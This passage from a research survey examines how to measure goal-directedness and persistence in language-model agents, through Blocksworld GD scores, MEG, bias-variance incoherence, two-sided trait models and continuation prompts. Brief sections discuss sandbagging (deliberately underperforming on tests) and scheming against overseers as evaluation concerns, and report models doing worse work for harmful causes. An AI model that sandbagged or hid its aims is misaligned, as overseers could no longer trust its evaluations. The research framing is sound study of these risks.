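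The score is also fairly insensitive to skipped measurements. Suppose an agent faces three blocks and stacks the two with the highest average readings. A rough calculation from the block heights and the noise gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that it would achieve:

| Readings per block | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 5 | 98% |
| 10 | 99% |

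A model that takes five readings per block in the subtask but only one in the full task still has a GD of about 0.93. To score 0.73, as in the invented example, it would also have to fail in some other way, such as leaving a block unmeasured or stacking the wrong one.

The Plan and Execute results show most clearly that GD differs from performance. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD scores because they did about as well as their subtask results predicted. The GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others on the full task, so their GD was lower. Random disturbances don't explain this, since the building subtask had them too.

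Everitt and colleagues speculate that models may be less "impatient" with a subtask at the end of a task, such as building, than with one at the beginning, such as measuring. Another possible reason is that the environment gives feedback when an action has gone wrong but never when an estimate is poor.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests GD reflects a fairly stable property of a model. Four unrelated tests would provide stronger evidence, because these tasks share an environment and most of their subtasks. The researchers dropped models that failed to understand a task and excluded runs that had not finished within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. The excluded runs came mainly from the smaller models, so those models' scores may leave out some of their worst behaviour.

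### Two checks modelled on persistence tests

In the first check, a model has to stack 15 blocks into one tower, which falls at a preset height. The model is told that strong winds caused the fall and can either stop or start again. In a published example, an early GPT-4 Turbo model's tower fell at five blocks, and the model reasoned that the task might not be feasible in such winds and stopped. Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at 11 blocks, and the model started again and stacked all 15.

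Everitt and colleagues report that models with higher GD scores tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models, which were three of the eight tested. Stopping is also a reasonable response to the message, which describes the conditions as very difficult and presents stopping as an acceptable choice. A model may stop because it is less persistent or because it predicts that the next tower will also collapse, which it has no way to rule out.

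The other check counts how many readings a model takes in the height estimation subtask before submitting an answer. It resembles a progressive ratio task, in which a rat must work harder for each further reward, except that here each further reading improves the estimate less. The typical error of an average of n readings is 10% / √n, so the second reading reduces it from 10% to 7.1%, while the tenth reduces it only from 3.3% to 3.2%.

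The median number of readings matched the goal-directedness ranking, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean matched it much less well because some models got stuck repeating the same command.

Repeated measurement can have other causes too. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five more recent models a simulated laboratory with 60 noisy measurements. Each measurement could test a new candidate protein or retest an old one. On an artificial set of candidates, two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements on retests. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75% and 94%, GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%. All five models ended with a worse candidate than either script.

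The three models that retested most apparently lacked new candidates worth trying. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced their retesting, while giving them a summary of their earlier readings changed it by at most five percentage points. Even when readings were exact and repeating one could add nothing, half to nearly all of their measurements were retests. A high retest count can therefore reflect a lack of new candidates to try rather than persistence.

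### Motivating and demotivating prompts

Everitt and colleagues also tried to change goal-directedness directly by adding either "Really go for it" or a statement that nothing really matters, "so why bother", to the instructions for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Information Gathering, the encouraging prompt improved performance and the discouraging one reduced it, especially with five blocks. They describe the encouraged model as still far from its ceiling. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash came too close to full goal-directedness on this task to be sure that it fell short. The difference might arise because the gap appears mainly with five blocks, while the headline score averages over three, four and five.

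*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such prompts on five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with tasks from programming to creative writing. Prompts that described a task as futile or meaningless consistently lowered both performance and apparent effort, as judged by another model. Encouragement, rewards and threats had mixed effects. This difference may arise because the futility prompt includes the words "no point in trying hard", which a model can interpret as an instruction to do less. If so, the prompt changes the goal rather than the model's readiness to pursue it.

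Nahum and colleagues also had the models rate their own motivation for each task from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated with performance (0.33 to 0.41), but they do not separate willingness from ability. When the models broke their ratings down, interest, challenge and value formed one factor, and mastery and fear formed another. The two factors correlated at 0.66, and both predicted overall motivation. A high rating may therefore partly reflect the model's ability at the task. The ratings are text that a model produces when asked, and Nahum and colleagues do not treat them as evidence of inner experience.

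More recent models respond to encouragement more consistently. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. They framed each task as a competition to win funding for a children's hospital. Adding a passage that stressed the importance of doing well produced significantly better work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. A panel of language models, not told which prompt produced each text, chose the encouraged version 76.8% of the time on average.

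Promising an outcome did not have this effect. Zhou and Ackerman had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies, to learn how it ranked them. They then promised the model that the winning text would bring about either a highly ranked outcome or a low-ranked one. The panel preferred the text written for the highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

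The success of the encouraging prompts suggests that these models do not fully use their writing capability by default. But encouragement also made the texts longer, and the panel tended to prefer longer texts. A win rate shows which text is better, but not how far either falls short of the model's best.

### Do subtask scores show what a model can do?

The method assumes that a small task requires less goal-directedness than a large one. If a model also held back on the subtasks, its GD score would be too high. Everitt and colleagues argue that if the assumption were false, either the models would have shown full goal-directedness or the length of the conversation would explain their shortfall.

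"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested the effect of conversation length on the Gemini models. Each model was given the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, rather than separately, so it estimated the height of each block in turn and then built the towers. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although the conversation was at least as long. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which also did worse in long conversations on the Combined task with four or more blocks.

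Length alone therefore doesn't explain the shortfall, but the procedure also left the model less to plan, because it divided the work into steps and made height estimation a separate job for each block. An examiner who tells a patient "now put on the other shoe" gives similar help. The improvement could come from this help with planning rather than from greater readiness to measure.

Everitt and colleagues use results from the height estimation subtask to measure capability when they calculate GD, but they also treat the number of readings a model takes in that subtask as a sign of goal-directedness. If some models stop measuring early because they are less goal-directed, their low accuracy understates their capability. Suppose a model could take ten readings per block but takes two in the subtask and one in the full task. By the rough figures above, its GD is about 0.96, but it would be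 about 0.92 if its capability were based on ten readings. The difference is small here but could be larger on a task where extra work improves the result more.

If a model deliberately underperformed on the subtasks, that would undermine the score in the same way. Zhou and Ackerman found that models produced worse work when success would benefit a harmful cause.

The ceiling can also be too low because a model may correct an error from one part of a task while doing the next, or may find a larger task clearer than an isolated exercise. Everitt and colleagues revised their prompts to reduce such effects.

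### Does the model see how the parts fit together?

The simulation assumes that the model knows how to combine its skills. If it doesn't, poor planning will look like low goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues inspected the records and found that models almost always understood that they should measure the blocks first and then consider different arrangements. But on the three tasks with two towers, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best, so the instructions explain that the task effectively requires checking every possible arrangement.

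Some failures still look more like poor reasoning than a lack of effort. In a published run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Flash estimated three blocks at 6, 8 and 6 cm. The best solution from those estimates was to leave the 8 cm block alone and stack the other two, making the lower tower 8 cm tall. The model instead stacked the 8 cm block with a 6 cm one, leaving a lower tower of 6 cm. Its estimates were good enough to find the right answer, so more readings would not have helped.

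In a run of Plan and Execute, a model correctly chose to leave the tallest block by itself. It then put that block on top of another and ended with a lower tower of 5.1 cm instead of 8.9 cm. This could be a building error of the kind the subtask already measures, or a failure to keep to the plan during a longer task. The GD score counts any excess of such errors on the full task as low goal-directedness, although better memory or planning might have prevented them.

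### Brevity and other trained goals

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can also come from a competing goal that the model acquired in training, such as brevity. The GD score still correctly measures pursuit of the given goal, but it does not show that the model would pursue other goals just as weakly.

Later work makes this explanation plausible. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) asked models for a 1,000-word essay. GPT-4o wrote 326 words, and 988 when also told to be as thorough as possible. A DeepSeek model went from 130 words to 712 with the same added instruction. Both could write more than they did by default. Ma and Liu suggest that training for conciseness may be responsible, but their experiment did not test the cause. It used only a few prompts and also made the models' output more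 random in the thorough condition.

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) finds a similar problem in agents that explore an environment. Developers typically optimise these agents to complete a task in as few interactions as possible, so the agents often miss details they would need for a deeper understanding. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) points out that every additional step costs money and takes time. In Blocksworld, an extra reading carries no penalty but lengthens the conversation. A model that has learned to save steps will take too few measurements by the test's standards, even if this habit suits most of its users.

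A tester could check for a preference for brevity by telling the model that length and time do not matter, or by attaching a known penalty to each measurement and varying it. If the model measured much more when told it could take its time, that preference would be the likely reason it had measured less before. "Really go for it" gives this permission only vaguely, so the modest improvement it produced does not settle the question.

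### Thomas Kwa's objections

In the forum post *GDM paper*, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa suggested three possible uses for the score. It could show that a model is not trying on an evaluation, so that the result underestimates the model's capability. An unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The score might also help forecast when models become capable of scheming, or hiding their real aims from the people who oversee them.

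Kwa doubted the last use because he expects scheming to need a different kind of goal-directedness, one closer to instrumental reasoning (working out which intermediate steps serve a goal). Blocksworld does involve some instrumental reasoning, since measuring is useful only for building a better tower. Arghal and colleagues tested another simple case, a maze in which GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key to open a door that blocked its way. It succeeded in all 100 runs. But in both tests the goal comes from the prompt and nothing rewards concealment, so neither shows whether a model would pursue a hidden goal of its own. At most, a high GD score is evidence that a model is ready to use its capabilities over several steps, which a scheming model would need to be.

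Kwa also objected that the test was nearly saturated. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95%, and even GPT-4 scored over 70%, which leaves little room to detect greater goal-directedness in later models. Everitt and colleagues emphasise that the models fell short of 1, but Kwa's objection is strong when it comes to comparing future models. The best scores were already hard to distinguish from a perfect one, and a model can skip most of its measuring and lose only a few points.

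Harder tasks could leave more room for differences between models. *ReplicationBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce the results of astrophysics papers, and the best of the seven models it tested scored only 22%. The researchers attribute part of the variation between models to persistence and the ability to handle long tasks. The best agent's median running time was more than 12 times that of the worst, but a long running time may reflect either persistence or skill at finding useful things to do. A low success rate does not imply a low GD, because calculating GD also requires knowing how well each agent could do if it used all its skills.

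Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the four GD tests on later models, so the scores describe models from 2024 and early 2025 and do not show whether goal-directedness has since increased. Arghal and colleagues cite the score, but they compare their model with the best possible route through a maze instead of the best its own capabilities allow. Karim and Keon compare their models with scripts. A new study would have to include reasoning models and use the same effort setting for the subtasks and the full task, since Sun and colleagues found that this setting changes how much work models do even on tasks they can solve at low effort.

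Finally, Kwa objects that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks, and only if the subtask results predict the result of the whole task. Tower building meets both conditions. Repairing software might divide into finding a fault, writing a fix and testing it, but a failed test can reveal that the agent looked for the fault in the wrong place. A simulation that drew errors for each part independently would not account for this, and its ceiling could be much too low.

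Everitt and colleagues accept that many tasks can't be divided so neatly into subtasks. They assume that goal-directedness is a general property of a model, so that a score on suitable tasks helps predict its goal-directedness on others. Rankings were similar across their tasks, but this supports the assumption only within Blocksworld, and Everitt and colleagues suggest testing it on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. Maximum entropy goal-directedness can be measured without subtasks, but it doesn't compare what the model does with the best it is capable of.

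## Can statistical models of behaviour tell pursuit of a goal from skill?

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) scores an agent on how well an assumed goal predicts its choices. A second statistical method compares an agent's errors across repeated runs, and a third estimates the strength of a trait from the tasks on which an agent succeeds or fails. With all three, poor skill and weak pursuit of the goal can produce the same number. MEG and the third method can separate the two in special cases, but only if the tester already knows something about the agent's skill.

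### How well does a goal predict a choice?

MacDermott and colleagues consider an agent goal-directed to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal helps to predict what it does. They calculate the score in four steps:

1. Describe the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number.
2. For every level of success an agent could have at this goal, find the most random behaviour that reaches that level. This avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.)
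3. Among these behaviours, pick the one that best predicts the agent's actual choices.
4. Compare its predictions with a guess that gives every option the same probability.

As a formula,

MEG = average over runs of Σ [log P − log (1/k)]

where P is the probability that the best prediction gave to the choice the agent made, k is the number of options, and the sum covers all the choices in a run.

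Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability q. The best prediction is then simply q, and with logarithms to base 2 the score in bits is

MEG = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

| How often the mouse approaches the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
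| 100% | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their score at 80% is 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69, which is the same proportion.

A mouse that approaches the cheese only 10% of the time also scores 0.53, because its avoidance of cheese is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance, but leave it unsigned for simplicity. The maximum score grows with the number of choices. A run of ten left-or-right choices can score up to 10 bits, so scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

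### Two mice with the same score

MEG does not remove the effect of skill. Suppose one mouse always goes to the side where it smells cheese, but its sense of smell is right only 80% of the time. Another mouse has a perfect sense of smell but tries to reach the cheese on only 60% of trials and picks a side at random on the rest. It also ends up at the cheese 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). Both mice score 0.28 bits, so the score does not distinguish the first mouse's lack of skill from the second's lack of drive.

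A tester who knows what each mouse smelled can tell the two apart by adding the smell to the model as the information the mouse acts on. The first mouse always makes the best possible choice given what it smelled, so its score rises to 1 bit, while the second mouse's score stays at 0.28. This works because the tester has measured the weak nose separately, much as the GD score relies on measuring subtasks.

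The effect of poor planning is harder to remove from the measurement. In the tasks that MacDermott and colleagues study, the candidate predictions differ only in one number, which represents how reliably the agent picks better options over worse ones. An agent that plans badly and an agent that often doesn't try both get a low value.

MEG could also distinguish agent A, which stops after one attempt, from agent B, which tries up to three times, but only if the tester applied it solely to the choice between trying again and stopping after a first failure. Suppose that another attempt has no penalty. Trying again then gives A a 50% chance of success and B a 20% chance, while stopping gives neither any chance. Multiplying all the utilities by a constant does not change MEG, so this difference in skill has no effect. With the minus sign for doing worse than chance, B scores 1 bit and A scores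 −1. Without it, both score 1, because A's stopping is as predictable as B's persistence.

If trying has a downside, an unskilled agent may do better to stop. The tester would then have to know the agent's chance of success before deciding whether stopping is evidence for or against goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues did not test this kind of choice.

### MEG in a small grid world

The experiments use CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent gains 10 points on the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 everywhere else, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. In the first experiment, the agent followed the best possible route, except that it made 10% to 90% of its moves at random. The more random moves it made, the closer its goal-directedness score came to zero. A random move could represent either clumsiness or a lapse in pursuing the goal, and the score would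 fall in both cases.

In the second experiment, the agent always played optimally, but the goal area grew from one square to several. Its score fell because even an agent without the goal would often reach a large target. A low score on an easy task may therefore simply mean that the task provides little evidence.

MacDermott and colleagues also searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The resulting score stayed high when the goal area grew, because the agent went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be aiming only at those, a narrower goal than the one it was optimising.

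The choice of goal also matters for language models. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if performing exactly those actions can count as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be of little use. They also warn that the calculation may be impractical for large problems.

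MEG also cannot detect the pursuit of an impossible goal, because it is always zero for an outcome that the agent cannot affect. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a grid without cheese, which gets the same score whether it searches for cheese or wanders about. An agent that spends hours trying to create a partition larger than the disk would also score zero for that goal, even though researchers who study blind goal-directedness worry about such persistence.

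Rajcic and Søgaard briefly describe a 2024 method by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to identify from a model's internal activity whether its training signal had been sparse or dense, and took sparsity as the mark of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave recognisable traces. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's method, because the experiment used weights instead of activity and tested which goal a network had instead of how goal-directed it was.

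### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

An agent may fail in the same way every time or in a different way on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to ask whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They run a model at least 30 times on most questions and divide its error into two parts:

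error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same error in every run, to 1, when its errors are entirely inconsistent.

On coding tasks, they compare the tests that the model's code passes with a perfect result. Suppose a task has a single test, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the agent passes in a fraction q of runs. The error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the error leaves q, so incoherence is the same as the success rate:

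| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Agent B | 0.512 | 0.262 | 0.250 | 0.488 |

In this simple case, the division adds no information to the score, which already failed to distinguish the two agents. It does add information when a benchmark has many tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has an incoherence of 0, while an agent that solves each task half the time has an incoherence of 0.5.

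Neither part of the error corresponds to skill or drive:

| | Mostly bias | Mostly variance |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Uses the same wrong method every time | Guesses |
| Weak pursuit of the goal | Always stops before the last step | Stops at a different point in each run |

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question to control for difficulty. Runs with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones but substantially more incoherent.

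*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper*, a forum post, explains how longer runs could lead to more varied answers whichever model produces them. A short argument may make only one or two of the possible answers look plausible, while long arguments can be found for many of them.

By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so extra reasoning does not seem to cause incoherence by itself. An unusually long run for a given question may instead mean that the model is struggling, which would make length a poor sign of persistence here too.

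Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. They conclude that larger models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of steps consistently. On that reading, the remaining incoherence is a lack of skill, since the models have learned what to aim at.

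Averaging several answers to the same question also suggests that some incoherence is unrelated to the pursuit of a goal. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to about a tenth, but it can't change what the model was aiming at in any of the runs.

### A dispute over what bias means

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment, meaning the consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. RobertM objects in the forum post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a lack of propensity. The smallest models in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they could not follow the program, rather than because they preferred a different objective. A broken model that always gives the same answer would also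 count as perfectly coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave a certain way, and asked what "propensity" meant here. He argued that simple measurements that change predictably with model size are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. He agreed that a broken model can be coherent by this definition. Another author conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested the narrower term "cross-sample error-consistency".

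The narrower term fits the evidence better. Knowing whether failures repeat helps prevent them, because a second run can catch an erratic error but not a consistent one. Telling whether an agent is unable or unwilling to succeed requires a further experiment, such as making it continue after it stops.

### When too much of a trait causes failure

Designers of psychological tests have long separated a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In item response theory, a standard formula for the probability of a correct answer is

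P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a determines how sharply the probability rises with ability. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and more ability always improves that chance.

That is the wrong shape for a trait such as caution, where both too little and too much can lead to mistakes. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

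P = C × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the trait. The constant C makes the probability reach 1 halfway between the limits. The researchers also make the curve steeper when the limits are close together, which keeps the probability near 0.5 at each limit. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the standard one, so a capability is a trait that an agent can never have too much of.

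One of their questions offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these options pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A reckless agent chooses the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the certain $10. The limits for risk aversion are −3 and 1. With a = 1 before the adjustment for steepness, the formula gives:

| Trait or ability level | Risk question | Standard question of difficulty 0 |
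|---|---|---|
| −4 | 17% | 2% |
| −3 | 54% | 5% |
| −1 | 100% | 27% |
| 1 | 54% | 73% |
| 2 | 17% | 88% |

An agent that fails this question could be at either end of the scale. The tester finds out which by asking many questions with different limits and looking for the trait level that best explains the successes and failures.

### Testing the two-sided model

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 questions for each of four traits: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on matters one knows nothing about. They kept the questions easy so that mistakes would reflect the trait rather than a lack of skill.

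They then instructed 12 language models to show each trait at seven levels, from −3 to +3. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and trait, the estimated and instructed levels correlated at 0.9 or higher. Introversion was the main exception, with only four of the 12 models reaching that figure. These results show that the method can detect a tendency when a prompt asks for it. They are weaker evidence that it can detect a tendency acquired in training, because nobody knows the true level of such a tendency.

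The researchers also tested whether traits help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. They trained a classifier on ratings of each question for 18 kinds of skill, then added ratings for the four traits. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One test used 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text did not answer, so that a model had to know when to say so:

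| Instructions to the model | Skill ratings only | Skill and trait ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.686 | 0.689 |
| Neutral | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| Overreach | 0.670 | 0.689 |

They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks not designed around a trait, using only three traits because colour preference was irrelevant. When the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen, the trait ratings improved its score by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of 12 models. When it had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks, the improvement was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

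Traits therefore seem to carry some information that skills do not, but the gain is small so far. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect traits to matter more for agents on long tasks, but they leave this to future work.

### Would persistence fit the model?

The battery that Romero and colleagues later built on this model leaves out persistence but includes some related traits, such as need for achievement (the tendency to pursue a standard of excellence in one's own performance) and temporal discounting (how much value a reward loses when it is delayed). The battery has only 72 questions for conscientiousness, while half of the traits have 420. Romero and colleagues have not yet used it to measure an AI system.

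The two-sided curve suits persistence because an agent can fail by having too little or too much of it. For example, it might give up on a task that needs a third attempt, or damage a virtual machine by trying to create an impossible partition.

The model gives every agent the same limits on a given question, but the persistence a task requires depends on the agent's skill. For at least a 90% chance of success, agent A needs four attempts at its task and agent B needs 11. A limit of four would therefore be right for A but far too low for B.

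Making the task easier, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did for other traits, would not solve this problem, because a task that every agent solves at the first attempt requires no persistence.

A tester could instead build the setback into the environment. Suppose a server rejects an agent's first three requests, whatever they contain, and accepts the fourth. Every agent that can send a request then needs exactly four attempts, which sets a lower limit for persistence. A second server could set an upper limit by returning a message that it has closed permanently, which would make further requests a mistake. Everitt and colleagues used a falling tower in a similar way, but the message after the fall made stopping sound reasonable.

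Each existing question in the battery separates two neighbouring levels on one side of the scale, so it can detect either too little of a trait or too much, but not both.

Romero and colleagues point out that a proposed new trait may turn out to be a capability. This might be partly true of persistence, because even with the first server, an agent has to infer that a rejected request may succeed later, and a weaker model may fail to do so.

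### Many goals fit the same behaviour

A mathematical result limits what any of these methods can establish. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward function, which represents what it values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the agent's reasoning, mistakes and biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

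The proof is very short. One can always posit a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour regardless. More natural explanations can conflict just as badly. Here are three for agent A stopping after a failed attempt:

| What agent A values | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Solving the task | Badly, because it overlooks that another attempt could succeed |
| Nothing | It stops whatever the reward |
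| Leaving the task unsolved | Well, because stopping keeps the task unsolved |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many fit the data, does not help here. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the agent values doing exactly what it did. Another explanation, about as simple as the sensible one, reverses both the values and the planner, so that the agent wants the opposite of what it seems to want and is systematically wrong about how to get it. The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

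Watching the agent in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because the planner can account for its behaviour in all of them. An observer also has to assume something about the agent's values or its planning.

Because the prompt states an AI agent's goal, a tester can measure how far the agent pursues that goal without working out everything it values. But the result still applies when the tester wants to know whether a shortfall comes from poor planning or weak pursuit. Making agent A try again shows that it could have solved more tasks, but not whether it overlooked that possibility or recognised it and stopped anyway.

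The GD score avoids the problem by relying on the assumption that a model can use a skill as well in a large task as in a small one. This is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind. It may be reasonable, and experiments can make it more or less plausible, but the agent's behaviour cannot prove it.

### A known goal may not be enough

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent always makes the choice it believes is best and correctly predicts the results of its choices in its training environment. For their main results, they also assume that the observer can see how well each outcome serves the agent's goal.

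They give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that is influenced by blood pressure. They construct two different accounts of how the disease works, both of which fit everything the AI has seen. By their equations, the first treatment succeeds in 40% of cases and the second in 60%. The accounts disagree once patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure:

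| | First treatment succeeds | Second treatment succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either account | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, first account | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, second account | 80% | 40% |

An AI that believes the first account will give these patients the second treatment, and an AI that believes the second account will do the opposite. Both have the goal of curing the patient, and both make the best choice given their beliefs. An observer who saw the second AI switch treatments might wrongly conclude that its goal had changed.

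Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes use an agent's behaviour to rule out certain choices under a new condition, particularly if that condition was already common during training. Because these results assume the goal is known, they describe limits on inferring the agent's beliefs and future choices. The paper later considers an agent that has learned a different goal from the one the observer can measure. Unless the observer assumes something about how the two goals are related, they can infer nothing about what the agent will choose in a new environment.

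Rajcic and Søgaard raise the more basic problem of deciding what the goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. Its behaviour in one maze fits all three, and one could keep refining the description indefinitely. The presence of other agents makes the goal even harder to identify. If two mice compete for the cheese, a mouse that moves away from it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell.

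Such cases are part of why Rajcic and Søgaard deny that a score like MEG can be objective. They suggest observing agents in realistic simulations, where researchers can study features such as persistence without first attributing a goal. They are also open to using existing measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

### Changing the value of the outcome

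Adapting the outcome devaluation test from rats to AI agents would give stronger evidence than a score from a single situation, because it would show whether an agent's behaviour changes when the goal does.

Suppose an agent has to prepare two reports from separate data, and halfway through, the user says one is no longer needed. If the agent's work depends on the goal, it should drop that report and continue the other, whereas an agent repeating a routine would continue both. Low skill should affect both reports, so it would not explain why the agent dropped only one. The tester would also have to ask the agent which reports the user still wants, since an agent might continue both simply because it missed the message.

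MacDermott and colleagues recognise that MEG lacks a test of this kind. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the agent normally encounters. Two almost identical agents can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the situation might distinguish true goals from ones that only happen to fit, but leave this to later work.

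Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiments come fairly close to testing whether a model's behaviour depends on the value of the outcome. The models' writing was insensitive to the value of the promised outcome by the standard of the animal experiments, although it got worse when success would benefit a harmful cause.

The two results need not conflict. A model may have learned to hold back from harmful work without adjusting its effort to outcomes in general. It may also treat as implausible a promise that its essay will change a government policy. In the animal experiments, by contrast, the rat has already experienced the change in the food's value.

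Each of these writing tasks also required only one text, so the results provide little evidence about persistence. The test with two reports could measure persistence directly by recording how many steps the agent spends on the unwanted report after the message and how long it keeps working on the other.

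## When an agent stops or drifts, has it run out of capability?

The simplest way to find out whether an agent could have done more is to tell it to continue after it stops. If its score then rises, it had not reached the limit of its capability when it stopped. The reason for the rise is harder to identify, because the prompt to continue changes several things at once.

### Telling an agent to go on

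Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, ran this experiment on a security benchmark of 41 tasks with two models whose weights anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. An automatic checker credits each run with up to 16 milestones. Each run had a budget of 2,000 turns, where a turn is one response from the model. Under the benchmark's original rule, a run ended when the model responded without using a tool, for example to say that it had finished or that it could not make further progress. 96.7% of DeepSeek's runs and 92.7% of MiMo's ended this way with turns left in the budget.

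In a second set of runs, the harness sent the model a fixed request to keep working each time it stopped. When the history grew too long, the model summarised it and started again from the summary, with its files intact.

| | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| Mean milestones when the first stop ended the run | 3.07 | 3.02 |
| Mean milestones when told to go on | 4.90 | 5.39 |
| Runs that gained milestones after the first stop | 53 of 116 | 22 of 41 |
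| Average gain after the first stop | 1.56 | 1.90 |

The last two rows compare each run with itself, so chance differences between the two sets of runs cannot explain their results. These rows also show that about half the runs gained nothing.

The gains soon faded. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 milestones between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Over the same period, the share of turns in which it tried to stop rose from 1.0% to 41.9%. Once a model had stopped in four of its last 20 responses, it almost never made further progress before the next summary. The gains were also larger on easier tasks. DeepSeek's score rose by 2.44 on the 21 tasks that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had fully solved, and by 1.20 on the other 20.

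### Premature judgments of impossibility

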